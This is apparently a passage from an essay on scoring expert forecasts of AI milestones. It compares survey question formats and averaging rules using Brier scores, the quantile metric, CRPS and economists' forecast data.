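The fixed-probabilities format scores better on the mathematics milestones, but so would any change that made the forecast dates earlier, such as dividing everyone's predicted number of years by three. Suppose a researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in 2050, and a badly worded question led her to write 2040. Her answer would be closer to the true date of 2026 but further from her belief. Outcome-based scores therefore don't show whether a format measures beliefs well or has a bias that happens to cancel part of the researchers' own error.

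The same problem affects comparisons of averaging rules. If Eve and Finn have exponential forecasts with medians of 10 and 40 years, averaging their probabilities gives a 12% chance of the event within three years, and averaging their years gives 8%. If the event happens in year three, averaging probabilities gets the better score, but only because it gave more probability to early dates. Median pooling can do much worse. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, fixed-years respondents gave FAOL a 6% chance within ten years on average, but the median was 0%. If FAOL arrived by 2033, the median would get the worst possible Brier score.

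Averaging helps most when errors go in both directions. Suppose Eve predicts that an event will happen in 10 years, Finn predicts 40, and it happens in 20. They are off by 10 and 20 years, or 15 on average, but the mean of their predictions is off by only 5. If the event happens in 3 years instead, they are off by 7 and 37 years, or 22 on average, and the mean of their predictions is also off by 22. *A universal method for evaluating the quality of aggregators* (Han and Budescu, 2019) reviews research showing that averages lose their advantage when a whole group is wrong in the same direction.

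Another problem is that early successes attract the most attention. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones an exponential waiting time with a median of 20 years. After three years, about ten of them should have happened. For those ten, every median would be at least 17 years too late, even though the forecaster had made no mistake. The mathematics milestones came to mind because AI had reached them, so they are a biased sample of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey. The ten tasks done by 2023 are biased in the same way. Scored alone, they favour the fixed-probabilities format by 0.15 to 0.26, but that lead reverses if the other 22 count as failures. A fair score has to include every task people forecast, whether or not it has happened.

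Nor is it true that forecasts about AI are always too late. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the first survey, the forecasts in 2022 and 2023 were later than in 2016, so researchers themselves seem to have decided that their earlier dates were too optimistic. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts that 421 people made about the state of AI at the end of 2025. They gave values for that date instead of dates for a milestone, so the results can't test the formats, but they do show errors in both directions:

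| | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software tasks) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half. Making every forecast more aggressive would have improved some and worsened others.

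### Putting both formats on one scale

Comparing formats is also difficult because each produces a different kind of answer. A probability can receive a Brier score, but a range of years needs a different scoring rule. Han and Budescu use the Q score, which penalises a range for being wide and for missing the true value. The 10% and 90% years in ESPAI form an 80% range. The penalty for such a range is a tenth of its width plus the number of years by which it missed. Ada's range was 10 to 90 years. If the event happened in year 4, her penalty would be 8 for the width and 6 for the miss, or 14 in total. We can't sensibly compare that 14 with another person's Brier score of 0.3.

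Han and Budescu's solution, the quantile metric, ranks each pooled forecast among the individual forecasts that went into it. Suppose 100 people name years, and their pooled range has a better Q score than 70 of them. Another 100 people give probabilities, and their pooled probability has a better Brier score than 60 of them. The pooled forecasts then score 70 and 60 on the same percentile scale. Han and Budescu developed the method because they knew of no earlier study comparing ways of averaging forecasts across different question formats. They tried it on Budescu and Du's stock price forecasts.

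A higher percentile doesn't mean that a format is more accurate. If the fixed-years format made everyone's forecasts worse, including the pooled forecast, the pooled forecast could still beat 60 of the 100 individual ones. The quantile metric measures how much a group gains from pooling its answers, so it would be useful for choosing an averaging rule within each format, but not for deciding whether ESPAI's 17 or 34 years is the better forecast.

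The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better suited to that question. It requires a full curve for each forecast, which ESPAI's analysts already fit. If the event happens at time $T$, the score is

$$\int_0^\infty \left(F(t)-H(t)\right)^2dt,$$

where $H(t)$ is 0 before $T$ and 1 from then on. This amounts to calculating a Brier score for every moment and adding them all up. The result is in years, and lower is better. Someone who is certain of a single date gets a score equal to the number of years they were off.

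Suppose Eve's answers imply an exponential curve with a median of 10 years when she names years, and 20 years when she gives probabilities. Her scores depend on when the event happens:

| Event happens in year | Median of 10 years | Median of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 7.1 |

The forecast with the earlier median does better if the event happens before year 20, and the other does better if it happens later. The CRPS puts both formats on one scale, but if all the milestones in a set arrived earlier than forecast, the format with the earlier dates would still score better.

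The score also needs an end date. Ben, who thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, has a curve that levels off at 80%. If the event happens, the 20-point gap between his curve and the outcome remains forever, so his score is infinite. Analysts can avoid this by stopping the calculation at a fixed year, such as 2100. They can also stop it at today's date, which lets them include milestones that haven't happened yet.

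Scoring the HLMI forecasts only up to today provides almost no evidence about which format is more accurate. If both formats gave exponential curves, with a median of 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 years for fixed years, three years without HLMI would have put the fixed-years format ahead by less than four days, on a scale where being off by a year adds a year to the score.

### Evidence from economists' forecasts

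The best evidence on averaging rules comes from questions that are answered frequently. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tests both rules on US economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles was more accurate than averaging probabilities, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. The survey collects probabilities for fixed ranges, so the more accurate rule required reconstructing each economist's curve.

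This is good evidence about forecasts of growth and inflation, but weak evidence about forecasts of HLMI. Economists can see recent figures and learn within a year or two how each forecast turned out. Their forecasts usually lie within a few percentage points of each other, and nobody can answer "never". A plain average of the years in ESPAI's answers would be useless because a few enormous numbers would dominate it, however well averaging quantiles worked for inflation.

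With inflation, researchers can also test a rule against many outcomes, some higher than expected and some lower. HLMI will arrive at most once, and which rule scores better can depend on when it arrives. If Eve and Finn's event happens in year 5, averaging their probabilities gets a CRPS of 10.8 and averaging their years gets 13.7 (lower is better). If it happens in year 30, averaging probabilities gets 8.8 and averaging years gets 7.3.
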